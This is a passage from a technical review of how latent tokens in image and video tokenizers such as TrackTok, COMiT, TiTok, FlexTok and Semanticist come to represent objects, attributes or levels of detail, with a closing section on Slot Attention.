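These scores are high for a model not trained in segmentation, but ImageNet photographs tend to have one subject near the middle, so a fixed central mask could also score well. Using a different threshold for each picture also lets the mask match the subject's size. The IoU's rise from pass to pass, seen at various thresholds, is more informative because the subjects were equally central throughout. Still, maps that become more compact will usually score higher even if they don't follow an object, and any best-of-many score will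 tend to rise as each pass adds tokens.

They attribute the narrowing to the repeated passes. For comparison, they built a version that produces all its tokens in one pass and trains on subsets of different lengths. Its maps looked less specialised, though this comparison was only by eye. The paper's own phrase, "signs of token specialization", is about as much as the evidence supports. One photograph of a zebra can't show whether the same token would still cover the zebra if it were elsewhere in the frame, or would cover a horse in another picture.

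### Fixed places in video tokenizers

Video provides a better test because objects move while much of the scene stays still. Pham and colleagues used video to examine LARP and AdapTok, the two older tokenizers that had high purity and a very low FG-ARI. LARP encodes a clip with a set of learned queries, which are starting vectors that are the same for every clip. AdapTok can vary the number of tokens between clips. Neither assigns its tokens to places in the frame.

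For 32 of the 1,024 tokens in each model, the researchers averaged the token's ablation maps over the validation clips of UCF-101, a collection of short videos of human actions. LARP's average maps were small, sharp spots that stayed in the same part of the frame throughout the clip. Together, the spots formed a fairly regular pattern of tiles. AdapTok's tokens had one or two such spots each. The spots of different tokens lay in different parts of the frame, so people always standing in the middle could not have produced this pattern.

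Training thus gave these models something close to the grid their architecture lacks. When a runner crosses the frame in a video encoded by LARP, she passes from one token's tile to the next, and the model has to encode her again in each. Guo and colleagues found tokens with similarly stable attention in image tokenizers.

Tiles also explain how purity can be high while FG-ARI is low. Pham and colleagues trained every model with 28 tokens per clip, a number taken from slot models, for the test on YouTube-VIS, a collection of videos with outlined objects. If 28 equal tiles divide a frame, each covers about 3.6% of it, so an object that fills 15% of the frame must extend over at least five tiles. Most of the object pixels in a tile may well belong to one object, which keeps purity high, but the object is split across several tiles, which lowers FG-ARI.

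This explanation combines results from two sets of models. The sharp spots come from the published versions of LARP and AdapTok, which use 1,024 tokens, and the low FG-ARI comes from versions with 28 tokens. The example videos from the 28-token versions show objects in fragments, so the two results probably reflect the same behaviour.

### Cluster queries in TrackTok

Pham and colleagues' own model, TrackTok, replaces the fixed starting vectors with ones computed from the clip. They call these cluster queries.

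1. V-JEPA 2.1, a frozen network that learned from video without labels, computes a feature vector for every block of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. A clip of 16 frames at 128 by 128 pixels gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of these vectors.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the feature vectors into K clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this 20 times. Blocks with similar features end up in the same cluster, even if they lie in different parts of the frame or in different frames.
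3. For every frame, the model averages the coordinates of the blocks in a cluster. It turns the sequence of average positions into one vector, which describes the path of the cluster through the clip.
4. The model builds each query by joining three pieces, q = c ⊕ ρ ⊕ φ. Here c is the centre of the cluster, ρ is the description of its path, and φ is a learned label that distinguishes queries from the same cluster. The symbol ⊕ means that one list of numbers is appended to another.
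5. The queries and all the feature vectors pass through a transformer. The model then discards the feature vectors and keeps the transformed queries as its latent tokens.

In LARP, a token's query contains no information about the clip, so the simplest way for tokens to differ consistently is to take information from different places. In TrackTok, a query for a dog's cluster already resembles the features of the dog's blocks, so it tends to take information from the dog wherever the dog appears.

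To measure the effect, Pham and colleagues also trained a version that keeps V-JEPA 2.1 but uses ordinary learned queries. The table shows scores out of 100 on 210 test videos.

| Model, 28 tokens per clip | Purity | FG-ARI per frame | mBO per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapTok | 83.1 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| LARP | 84.5 | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| TrackTok without cluster queries | 84.9 | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| TrackTok | 93.8 | 21.3 | 25.2 |

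The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the two TrackTok versions share their features and their kind of token. Cluster queries more than doubled the FG-ARI between them. These scores are for single frames, so they don't depend on the procedure that links tokens between clips. LARP and AdapTok differ from TrackTok in several ways at once. For example, each of their tokens is one of 8,192 codebook entries (13 bits, or 364 bits for a whole clip), while each TrackTok token is a list of 64 unquantised numbers.

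The average maps are consistent with this. On UCF-101, the 32 tokens of the version without cluster queries tile the frame much as LARP's do. With cluster queries, every token's average map is spread almost evenly over the frame, but the maps for single clips cover people and other coherent parts of the scene.

An FG-ARI of 21.3 is still modest, given that a perfect score is 100. If a token lies entirely within an object, its IoU with that object is the share of the object that it covers, so a mean mBO of 25.2 would correspond to a best token that covers about a quarter of its object. Half of the test videos have at most two annotated objects, so the model could easily split each object among several of its 28 tokens. Pham and colleagues also found that when a scene changes a great deal within a clip, an object sometimes passes from one token to another. They regard this as useful flexibility,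 but it is a failure of the persistence that TrackTok is supposed to provide.

Part of the result comes from the k-means step, which groups blocks with similar V-JEPA 2.1 features. Those features separate many objects even before the autoencoder is trained. The test isn't circular, because ablation maps measure which pixels change after decoding, and the transformer could have mixed the clusters before then. But scoring the original clusters against the same outlines would show how much the trained encoder improves or worsens the match.

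It is also unclear whether the tokens follow individuals or kinds of things, because they come from clustering by similarity. K-means groups the features before the model adds positions, so two similar dogs might well fall into one cluster. But in one test video with four annotated objects, TrackTok kept each of several runners in a separate track over 62 frames. V-JEPA's features must have differed enough between the runners to separate them, but they may not differ enough between sheep in a flock.

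### Reading a picture in crops

*COMiT* changes how the encoder receives the picture without changing the starting vectors. All 256 tokens begin with the same codebook value. The model reads a 96-by-96-pixel crop of a 256-by-256 picture, rewrites the whole sequence of tokens, rounds each token to one of 64,000 values, and moves to the next crop. Training uses one to nine such readings, and in about half of cases the first covers the whole picture instead of a crop. The same network then generates the full picture from noise, guided by the tokens.

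Two design choices are meant to keep tokens from settling into fixed roles. The model receives each crop's offset from the previous crop instead of its absolute position, so that parts of the sequence don't specialise in fixed areas of the image. The number of crops also varies at random, because a model that always reads the same number could reserve certain tokens for each crop. An experiment confirmed the second concern. After the first crop, 36.7% of token positions still held little information about the image in a version trained with exactly four crops, compared with 4.7% in a version trained with a random number. A token can thus specialise by the order in which crops are read, rather than by object or place.

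COMiT also uses semantic supervision through two losses based on DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels and whose features already separate many objects. One loss matches the model's vectors for the picture to DINOv2's features patch by patch. The other matches the average of the tokens to DINOv2's summary of the whole picture. The researchers trained one version without the second loss and another without local crops. They tested both versions and the full model on whole pictures read in a single step, so any difference must come from training.

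| Training of the base model | Classification accuracy | Mean best IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.9% | 0.527 |
| Without semantic supervision of the tokens | 72.3% | 0.507 |
| Without local crops | 80.9% | 0.338 |

Removing the supervision lowered classification accuracy by 10.65 points but IoU by only 0.020, while removing the crops lowered accuracy by 1.97 points and IoU by 0.189. The researchers conclude that supervision mostly determines how much category information the tokens hold, and that crops mostly determine where in the sequence the model stores it. The results are good evidence that the two interventions do different things, because if one version were worse than the other overall, it should have scored lower on both measures.

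It is less clear that the crops make tokens follow objects. The IoU here is the best-of-256 score that *COMiT* calls an oracle diagnostic, and compact maps can raise it without following objects. The crops may well make maps compact, since each crop covers only about 14% of the frame and the model has often filled its tokens from single crops.

The small effect of supervision is also uncertain. Each row of the table is a single trained model, and the published error margins cover the choice of test pictures but not the variation between training runs. Another full version, which differed in how far the training signal travelled back through the crops, reached an IoU of 0.566, which is 0.039 above the standard model and about twice the effect of removing the supervision. The effect of the crops is much too large to dismiss for these reasons. The version "without" supervision of its tokens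 also kept the patch-by-patch loss, so DINOv2 still influenced it.

A second test used 230 large objects in 119 COCO photographs, which often show several things away from the centre. An object counted as located if at least one token's map overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. The large version of COMiT located 36.5% of the objects, compared with 21.7% for FlexTok, another 1D tokenizer with 256 tokens that was also trained with DINOv2's patch features.

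This gap arises partly because the large model has both crops and extra supervision of its tokens. The base model without that supervision is a closer match for FlexTok, though it has only about a fifth as many parameters. It located 23.5% of the objects, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to +7.2 points, so the two are effectively tied. Among the base versions, removing the crops lowered the rate from 25.7% to 17.4%, with an interval for the loss from 1.4 to 14.8 points. Crops therefore help on harder pictures too, though the size of the benefit is much more uncertain. Moving from the base to the large model raised the rate by about 11 points, more than the crops did, but a still larger model located slightly fewer objects, at 34.8%.

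Even the best model failed to locate nearly two thirds of the large objects, although any of 256 tokens could be chosen for each one. When the test required an IoU above 0.75, the model located 3.5% of them. Many tokens evidently cover roughly the right area, but very few match an object's outline.

### What makes vectors follow objects

Compression alone doesn't seem to be enough to make tokens follow objects. TrackTok without cluster queries still divided the frame into tiles when it had only 32 tokens for a whole clip, even though using one token per object would have avoided encoding the same runner again in every tile.

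A model trained mainly to reconstruct may not develop tokens aligned with objects, because such tokens made reconstruction worse in tests by Pham and colleagues, although they were easier to generate from. The researchers used the Fréchet video distance, a counterpart of rFID for video in which lower is better. With 128 tokens, TrackTok scored 66.0 for reconstruction, and the version without cluster queries scored 55.7. A variant of LARP with unquantised tokens, which had neither V-JEPA features nor cluster queries, scored 15.3. The order reversed when the researchers trained a generator on each set of tokens and scored the new videos, with 125.5 for TrackTok, 185.5 without cluster queries and 555.3 for the LARP variant. At 256 tokens, the advantage of cluster queries in generation almost disappeared, with scores of 128.7 with them and 129.1 without.

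Pham and colleagues describe fixed places as the default outcome whenever a tokenizer can give each query a fixed role. That is probably too general. COMiT without local crops can give its queries fixed roles, yet its attention spread over the whole picture instead of dividing it into tiles. ALIT had neither crops nor cluster queries, and some of its tokens narrowed to objects or their parts. The COMiT and ALIT observations rest on attention maps, while Pham and colleagues' finding rests on ablation maps, so the models may differ less than they appear to. The experiments do support the conclusion that tokens can divide up a picture in several ways, and that a good reconstruction doesn't require them to divide it by object.

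Semantic features help, but they don't determine which token represents which part of the image. TrackTok without cluster queries still assigned its tokens to fixed places, even though it had the same V-JEPA features as the full model. In COMiT, the extra supervision greatly improved classification but barely changed the maps. Semantic features may still be necessary, because TrackTok's clusters depend on them and every version of COMiT learned from DINOv2. Of these three models, only ALIT had no such teacher, and the evidence that its tokens follow objects is the weakest.

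The largest differences came from how the image is read in. Cluster queries and local crops both weaken the connection between a token's position in the sequence and a fixed area of the frame. A cluster query starts with content that may be anywhere, and a crop can bring any part of the picture to the same set of tokens. The evidence is stronger for cluster queries, because the videos contain movement and the ablation maps show an effect on the decoded pixels, while the evidence for crops comes from attention maps of still photographs.

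A token can follow an object through one clip without being dedicated to it. TrackTok's tokens form a set with no fixed order, and their average maps show no preference for any part of the frame. A token that follows a dog through one TrackTok clip may encode a wall in the next, so finding the dog again would require searching all the tokens. In the COCO test, the best matches for the 230 objects came from 126 different token positions in the large COMiT model and 59 in FlexTok, so neither model relied on one position for "the main object".

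## Do some vectors hold categories and global attributes while others hold detail?

In the models that came closest to following objects, a token's position in the sequence is a poor guide to its content. But in one well-studied 1D tokenizer, the same few positions control whole-image properties, such as blur or lighting, from one image to the next. In others, a few tokens are enough to identify the category, or training puts coarse content at the start of the sequence and detail at the end.

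### Attribute positions in TiTok

The best evidence that some vectors specialise in particular attributes comes from the 32-token version of TiTok. Lao Beyer and colleagues compared its class means and found that, for several attributes, only a few token positions stood out, and these positions varied by attribute.

This comparison shows that a position's values vary with an attribute, but the decoder might still take the attribute from somewhere else. The researchers also searched for the codebook entry that changes the picture most at each position, which partly addresses this possibility. Many of the resulting pictures still looked natural, and most of the changes matched the attribute that the class comparison had linked to that position. This agreement provides some evidence for the link because the class comparison depends on CLIP's labels and never uses the decoder, while the replacement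 test uses the decoder and no labels.

The replacement test maximises the difference in pixels, so it favours attributes that affect the whole frame. A position that controlled both the lighting and the direction of a dog's gaze would appear to control only the lighting.

The researchers also copied the token at the chosen position from a reference picture into a target picture. Background blur, lighting and sharpness transferred to almost any target, even one with a different subject. An arbitrary picture that the researchers had blurred artificially also worked as a reference. This is a useful control because artificial blur breaks the link between blurred backgrounds and the subjects that usually have them, such as birds.

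Lao Beyer and colleagues show one case where pose transferred and one where it did not, and they describe the control over such properties as limited. This is probably because a pose belongs to an object. "Facing left" has to be combined with the dog's shape and position, which other tokens may hold, whereas a decoder can blur a background whatever is in front of it. The experiments thus support dedicated positions for the appearance of the whole picture, but not for the content of objects. Even for blur and lighting, the evidence for reliable transfer consists of examples, with no success rate over a large set of pictures.

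Information about category is more spread out across tokens than information about blur. For each of the 32 token positions, the researchers learned a table that predicts an ImageNet class directly from the token's value. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits and a token has 12, so one token could in principle hold the class. But accuracy was poor at every position, though higher at those that had differed most between classes.

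They also trained a linear probe on all 32 tokens, removed the least useful token, retrained the probe, and repeated this until no tokens were left. The most important positions were 11, 12, 4 and 24 in the encoder's output before quantisation, and 4, 11, 18 and 12 in the quantised tokens. Three positions appear in both lists, so a small group seems to matter most for category, but no single token is dedicated to it.

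Quantisation appears to be important for these roles. Lao Beyer and colleagues did not find the same close match between positions and attributes in another version of TiTok, which also has 32 tokens but uses continuous vectors and the training objective of a VAE. One possible reason is that mixing two properties in one quantised token uses up codebook entries. In the sum-and-difference code for dogs and cats, A needed three values (2, 0 and −2), whereas a vector for species alone needs only two. A continuous vector has no fixed number of values, so an encoder can mix properties in it without using up entries. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two versions of TiTok.

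### Content and Detail tokens

Guo and colleagues studied a wider range of 1D tokenizers, comparing how much each token's attention varied between pictures with how much a linear probe relied on that token. In tokenizers without semantic supervision, the tokens attended to much the same places in every picture, and the probe relied little on most of them. In tokenizers with semantic supervision, most tokens were still Detail tokens, whose attention stays in fixed places, but a few were Content tokens, whose attention changes with the picture. The probe relied heavily on the Content tokens, which followed the foreground object in the examples shown.

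TiTok had token positions for blur and lighting even though it was trained without semantic supervision. The two findings are compatible because a token could estimate the lighting from the same few patches in every image. It would then count as a Detail token even though it held an attribute of the whole image.

Guo and colleagues tested how well each group of tokens supports reconstruction and classification in the 256-token model with two Content tokens. The model was trained both to reconstruct images and to predict, from the quantised tokens, the features of SigLIP2, a frozen network trained on captioned pictures.

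| Tokens kept | Number | Linear probe accuracy | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 256 | 69.80% | 1.52 |
| Content | 2 | 66.97% | over 300 |
| Detail | 254 | 67.66% | 1.56 |

The two Content tokens make up less than 1% of the sequence, but a probe on them alone reaches 96% of the accuracy of a probe on all the tokens. Category information is therefore concentrated in these two tokens, though not exclusively. Removing them hardly affects reconstruction, raising rFID by only 0.04, and decoding from them alone fails completely.

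rFID could miss a change of category in individual pictures, but removing a single Content token also left the pixels almost unchanged. The decoder therefore probably gets enough information to draw the dog from the remaining tokens, whether or not any of them encodes "dog" as such.

The category information in the Detail tokens could have two origins. Each token may have collected some evidence from its own part of the picture, such as fur or an ear, which adds up when the probe averages 254 of them. Alternatively, the Detail tokens may have received the category from the Content tokens, because the tokens exchange information in every layer of the encoder. In that case, removing the Content tokens after encoding would not remove the information they had already passed on. Blocking attention from the Detail tokens to the Content tokens during encoding would help distinguish the two.

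The averaging also makes the figure for all 256 tokens hard to interpret. The two Content tokens make up 2/256, or 0.8%, of that average, so 69.80% is not an upper limit on the category information in the sequence. Guo and colleagues' own tokenizer, which sends each token through a few of several specialised subnetworks, has 20 Content tokens. A probe on these alone is right 76.01% of the time, compared with 74.05% for all 256, evidently because the other 236 dilute the average.

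Removing the 20 Content tokens raises that model's rFID from 1.37 to 2.08, so its decoder uses them to some extent. Removing 20 Detail tokens instead would show whether this increase is unusually large for 20 tokens.

The second training task probably explains why the autoencoder has tokens that its decoder hardly needs. SigLIP2's features are rich in category information, and a token that helps to predict them lowers the total loss even if it contributes nothing to the pixels. If this is right, the Content tokens have their role mainly because of the teacher network, and reconstruction alone would not have produced them.

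The comparison across tokenizers fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because those models also differ in architecture and in other parts of their training. Training the same model with and without the teacher would be a cleaner test. *COMiT* came close to this, but its comparison kept one of the model's two semantic losses.

A tokenizer can hold category information without losing detail. In *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer called SemTok with and without two losses that match it to a SigLIP network. The version trained with the losses had a better rFID (0.88 versus 1.08) and reconstructed pixels slightly more accurately.

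### How nested dropout puts coarse content first

The roles in TiTok and the Content tokens emerged without anyone assigning them to positions. Other tokenizers have a training procedure that makes the start of the sequence more important than the end. Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025), in *FlexTok*, used a method called nested dropout:

1. The encoder turns a picture into 256 tokens. Each token can take information from every patch, but only from tokens that come before it in the sequence.
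2. The model rounds each token to one of 64,000 possible values.
3. The training procedure draws a random number k between 1 and 256, keeps the first k tokens and masks the rest.
4. The decoder has to reconstruct the picture from the tokens that remain.

When every k is equally likely, token i is kept with probability (257 − i)/256, which is 100% for token 1, about 50% for token 128 and 0.4% for token 256. The last tokens therefore get very little training. To correct this, the researchers also tried drawing k from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, which gives the last token a one-in-nine chance of being kept.

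A small example shows why this procedure creates an order. Suppose a picture has three pieces of information that each fit into one token. Knowing the layout lowers the reconstruction loss by 10, knowing the colours by 3, and knowing the textures by 1. Without any tokens, the loss is 14.

| Order of the tokens | Loss with 1 token | Loss with 2 | Loss with 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, colours, textures | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
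| Textures, colours, layout | 13 | 10 | 0 | 7.7 |

Ordinary training uses all three tokens every time, so both orders give a loss of 0 and training favours neither. Nested dropout minimises the average loss over all lengths, which is much lower when the most useful information comes first.

"Most useful" means whatever lowers the loss most, which need not be the category. If the colour of a large lawn affects the loss more than the species of a small animal, the lawn's colour will come first. FlexTok's loss gives category some extra weight, because training also matches the decoder's internal features to DINOv2's.

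The decoder is a generative model closely related to diffusion. It starts from noise and uses the tokens as guidance, so it can produce a complete, sharp picture even from a single token by generating any details the token doesn't specify.

Bachmann and colleagues trained a second network to generate FlexTok tokens from an ImageNet class label. The pictures' FID, the counterpart of rFID for newly generated pictures, was below 2 for lengths from 8 to 128 tokens. Reconstructions also become only slightly more realistic as a set when more tokens are used. Guo and colleagues list an rFID of 1.61 for FlexTok with 32 tokens, and Qu and colleagues list 1.45 with 256, possibly for a different size of the model.

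The extra tokens do bring each reconstruction closer to its original. On the project page for *FlexTok* (2025), the researchers compare each image with its reconstruction using the average error per pixel and DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. Both measures improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled, up to 256.

Category is settled much earlier in the sequence. When the researchers ran a classifier on images generated from a class label, the share classified correctly rose with the number of tokens and levelled off at around 32. This suggests that the first eighth of the sequence holds most of the information the classifier uses, and that the other 224 tokens mainly add detail. The classifier was based on DINOv2, whose features FlexTok was trained to match, so it may have recognised the intended classes more readily than another classifier would.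 The test also used generated sequences. Classifying images decoded from the first tokens of real photographs would show more directly where the encoder puts the category.

FlexTok's first token can take 64,000 values, so it sorts pictures into 64,000 groups. That would be more than enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the accuracy keeps rising well after the first token. The groups probably reflect layout and colour as well as subject, and they don't match the classes neatly.

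Because the decoder starts from random noise, decoding a short sequence several times also shows which details its tokens leave open. Bachmann and colleagues did this with ten noise patterns for each of two prompts. Pictures of a single red apple on a white background soon became nearly identical as the number of tokens grew, and 4 to 16 tokens were enough to satisfy the prompt. Pictures of a rocket painted on a brick wall kept varying at higher token counts and needed at least 64 tokens to satisfy the prompt. Differences between pictures decoded from the same tokens cannot have come from those tokens, so this test avoids crediting a token with details that the decoder added.

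### Semanticist and principal components

*"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tokenizer, Semanticist, based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a classical method for summarising data with a few directions. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The first k directions reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error possible for any k directions.

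Semanticist's training aims at a similar property for tokens. The encoder produces a sequence in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The training procedure picks a random position k′ and replaces the token there and all later ones with a single learned "null" token:

(z₁, …, z_K) → (z₁, …, z_{k′−1}, z_∅, …, z_∅)

As in FlexTok, early tokens are kept more often than late ones, so it helps to put the most useful information in them. Wen and colleagues argue mathematically that each token explains less of the variation than the one before, and that the tokens' contributions do not overlap. They also point out that this order need not separate meaning from low-level detail. The first token could still mix the subject of the picture with its overall sharpness.

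They found this kind of mixing in older tokenizers. For TiTok, they kept the first k tokens, replaced the rest with an average token, and measured the power spectrum of the decoded picture, which shows how much of its variation is coarse and how much is fine. As they kept more tokens, both the recognisable content and the spectrum changed, so the same tokens were supplying the subject and the sharpness. This test is somewhat unfair to TiTok, because TiTok was never trained to decode partial sequences, and an average token may not resemble any codebook entry.

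Wen and colleagues' remedy was a diffusion decoder. It can invent plausible detail, so the tokens don't have to encode how sharp a normal photograph is. The spectrum of Semanticist's pictures stayed close to that of the original with any number of tokens. The division between coarse and fine tokens therefore depends partly on the decoder, since one that predicts pixels directly must get the detail from the tokens or leave the picture blurred.

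A linear probe on Semanticist's tokens reached up to 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The reconstructions improved on the best previous rFID by almost 10%, and 64 tokens were enough to reconstruct an image well. A generator trained on only 32 of the tokens performed about as well as the best models of the time. These results show that ordered tokens can hold category information and still support good pictures. However, the probe's accuracy does not measure the order, because a tokenizer with unordered tokens could reach the same accuracy.

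### An order that training imposes

The strength of the order depends on how often training removes the later tokens. *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes STAT, a tokenizer that also has 256 tokens, and reports that it puts coarse structure first. The first stage of training keeps between 160 and 256 tokens. Because the first 160 are always present together, this stage doesn't train the model to put coarser content in token 1 than in token 160.

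In the second stage, STAT learns a separate probability of keeping each token. One penalty discourages these probabilities from rising along the sequence, and another term gives more tokens to pictures that are hard to reconstruct. This could order the first 160 tokens, but only if their probabilities differ. Chen and colleagues show that complex pictures receive more tokens, but this doesn't show what each token contains. FlexTok and Semanticist, which use much shorter sequences in training, provide stronger evidence that the earliest tokens hold the coarsest content.

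Imposing an order on the tokens can also make reconstruction worse. Qu and colleagues compared SemTok, which has no order, with a sequential version. The sequential version had a worse rFID (1.22, compared with 0.88) and less accurate pixels. This is a single comparison from researchers who favour unordered tokens, but the direction of the effect is plausible, because a model that must do well at every sequence length has to make compromises that a model trained only on the full sequence can avoid. The result also suggests that a coarse-to-fine order comes from the training objective, so tokens trained only for the best full reconstruction would not necessarily develop one.

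### Levels of detail and objects

A token that holds coarse content has specialised by level of detail, which is different from specialising by object. Suppose a model encodes a picture of a dog and a cat on a lawn into three tokens.

| Specialisation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object | The dog: species, position, fur | The cat: species, position, fur | The lawn: colour, extent, grass |
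| By level of detail | Two pets on a lawn | Breeds, positions and main colours | Fur and blades of grass |

In the first row, changing token 1 would alter the dog but not the cat. In the second row, changing any token could alter both animals, and no single token contains everything about the dog. Decoding only token 1 would produce a recognisable subject in either case, so a clear object in a one-token picture does not show which case applies.

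FlexTok's examples resemble the second row. When the prompt was for a corgi's head in the form of an exploding nebula, the first two tokens produced an artistic picture of a dog, and later tokens added the breed and the nebula. The information about the dog is therefore split between early and late tokens, and the late tokens also describe the background. In a picture of a crowd, the first tokens showed that there were people in colourful clothes, but specifying each person's position and clothing took many more tokens.

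Nested dropout would favour a token for each object only if describing one object completely lowered the loss more than describing the whole scene roughly. That could happen in a portrait, where one subject fills most of the frame. In a scene with several objects of similar size, a rough description of all of them will usually lower the loss more than a complete description of one. This fits the earlier test on photographs with several objects, in which fewer than a quarter of the large objects had a FlexTok token whose attention map matched them well.

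## What happens when a model is built to give each object its own vector?

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct images does little to make it put a whole object into one vector, and nested dropout usually favours a rough description of the whole scene. Researchers who want one vector per object have therefore changed the encoder so that it must divide the picture among its vectors, which are called slots. Most slot models use Slot Attention, a procedure that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

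### How Slot Attention divides a picture

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors f₁ to f_N, which include information about each cell's position.
2. The model draws K starting slots at random from a single bell curve. Training adjusts the mean and spread of this curve, and all slots share them.
3. Every slot sⱼ forms a query q and every feature vector fᵢ forms a key k. The score of the pair is Mᵢⱼ = k(fᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where D is the length of the queries and keys.
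4. The model turns the scores into shares, wᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots. The shares of each feature vector therefore add up to 1 across all slots.
5. Each slot takes in a weighted mean of the features, uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(fᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ, where v is another learned projection.
6. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that combines old and new information, computes the slot's next value from sⱼ and uⱼ. A second small network can refine the result.
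7. The model repeats steps 3 to 6, usually three times in all.

Step 4 is the main difference from ordinary attention, which makes each query's weights add up to 1 across the picture, so two queries can both put all their weight on the dog. In Slot Attention, a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, which is why the slots are said to compete.

An example with two slots and four pixels shows the effect. Each pixel has one feature, its colour, which is 2 for brown and −2 for green. Pixels 1 and 2 belong to a brown dog, and pixels 3 and 4 to a green lawn. Slot A starts at 0.3 and slot B at 0.1, so both are slightly closer to brown than to green. Without the learned parts, a score is the pixel's feature times the slot's value, and the weighted mean of the pixels' features becomes the slot's next value.

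| Pixels | Feature | Score with A | Score with B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (dog) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 4 (lawn) | −2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A's four shares add up to 2, so its next value is (0.60 × 2 + 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 2 − 0.40 × 2) / 2, or about 0.4. B's next value is about −0.4. A's share of each dog pixel rises to 0.83 in the second iteration and 0.99 in the third. B started on the brown side but ends up representing the lawn, because A matched the dog better. With ordinary attention, the first iteration would move A to about 1.07 and B to about 0.39, and further iterations would bring both close to 2, so both slots would represent the dog and the lawn would have no slot.

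This stripped-down version is close to soft k-means clustering. Locatello and colleagues tested such a version on CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, and it scored an FG-ARI of 75.5 out of 100. The full version scored 98.8, so the learned parts improve the result considerably.

The decoder handles each slot separately. It copies the slot to every cell of a grid, adds the cell's position, and computes a picture x̂ₖ and a mask mₖ that shows where the slot applies. At every pixel the masks add up to 1 across slots, and the reconstruction is

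x̂ = Σₖ mₖ · x̂ₖ

Training minimises the usual reconstruction loss. The full model also reached an FG-ARI of 91.3 on Multi-dSprites, which consists of flat, overlapping shapes, and 99.5 on Tetrominoes, a set of simple block figures. The Tetrominoes score excludes one of the five training runs, in which the slots divided the picture into stripes.

That failure is possible because, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by image region. The four-pixel example separated dog from lawn only by colour, so a brown fence would have gone to the dog's slot. Colour was not essential on CLEVR6, where a model trained on greyscale pictures still scored 98.5. But on Multi-dSprites, with white shapes on a black background, the score was only 69.4.

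### Binding to an object and dedication to a category

Even when the slots divide a picture perfectly, no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, such as dogs. All slots start from the same distribution and pass through the same weights, so they differ only in their random starting values. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the starting slots reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. If the model encodes the same photograph of a dog twice with new random draws, the dog might be in slot 3 the first time and slot 5 the second.

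A slot is bound to a dog if it holds that dog in one picture, and dedicated to dogs if it holds them consistently across many pictures. Slot Attention is designed to bind slots to objects, but it prevents any slot number from being dedicated to a particular object or category. Every slot number has the same distribution of values over many pictures, so the class-mean comparison that found attribute positions in TiTok would give every slot the same score, apart from chance differences.

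Locatello and colleagues deliberately made the slots interchangeable, arguing that slots specialised for one type of object could generalise poorly. A dog slot would have no use in a picture without dogs, and a single one would not be enough for a picture with two. Their comparison model, in which an ordinary network produced slots in a fixed order, scored only 60.4 on CLEVR6. Giving each slot its own starting distribution also lowered the scores for object discovery. Because the slots are interchangeable, a model trained with 7 slots on scenes of up to six objects could use 11 slots on scenes of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well.

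If a slot model encodes categories, it must do so in the slots' values, not their numbering. For example, the vectors for dogs may lie in one region of latent space, whichever slots hold them. *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion* (Jiang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) looked for such regions by clustering slots from many pictures with k-means. On FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, the clusters corresponded to hair, faces, clothing and backgrounds. Taking one slot from each cluster and decoding them together produced a new portrait. But the clusters may reflect position as well as category, because hair and clothing have usual places in a portrait and each slot has to encode where its content belongs.

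The evidence from more varied photographs is weaker. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) clustered the slots of their model, DINOSAUR, and compared the clusters with 27 broad categories in COCO. The mean IoU was 13.4%, but it rose to 24.0% when they instead clustered the average features that a pretrained network had computed for each slot's image region. The slots marked out meaningful regions, but their own values grouped less clearly by category. One likely reason is that slots also encode position. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) argues that decoders that handle each slot without the surrounding picture force slots to store absolute coordinates.

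### From rendered scenes to photographs

Slot Attention succeeded on pictures of simple solids but not on realistic ones. Seitzer and colleagues tested it on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes that each contain three to ten scanned objects and a detailed background. They also scored two baselines, one that cuts every picture into regular blocks and one that applies k-means to the features of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

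| Method on MOVi-C | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 |
| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| K-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 |

Slot Attention did no better than blocks that ignore the picture. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that pixel reconstruction is to blame, because a model can quickly reduce the error by matching colours, without separating any objects. DINOSAUR therefore reconstructs DINO's features instead of pixels:

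loss = ‖Decoder(s₁, …, s_K) − h‖²

Here h is the set of features that DINO computes for the picture's patches. These features are fairly uniform within an object even where its colours vary, so a slot that covers one object has less to encode.

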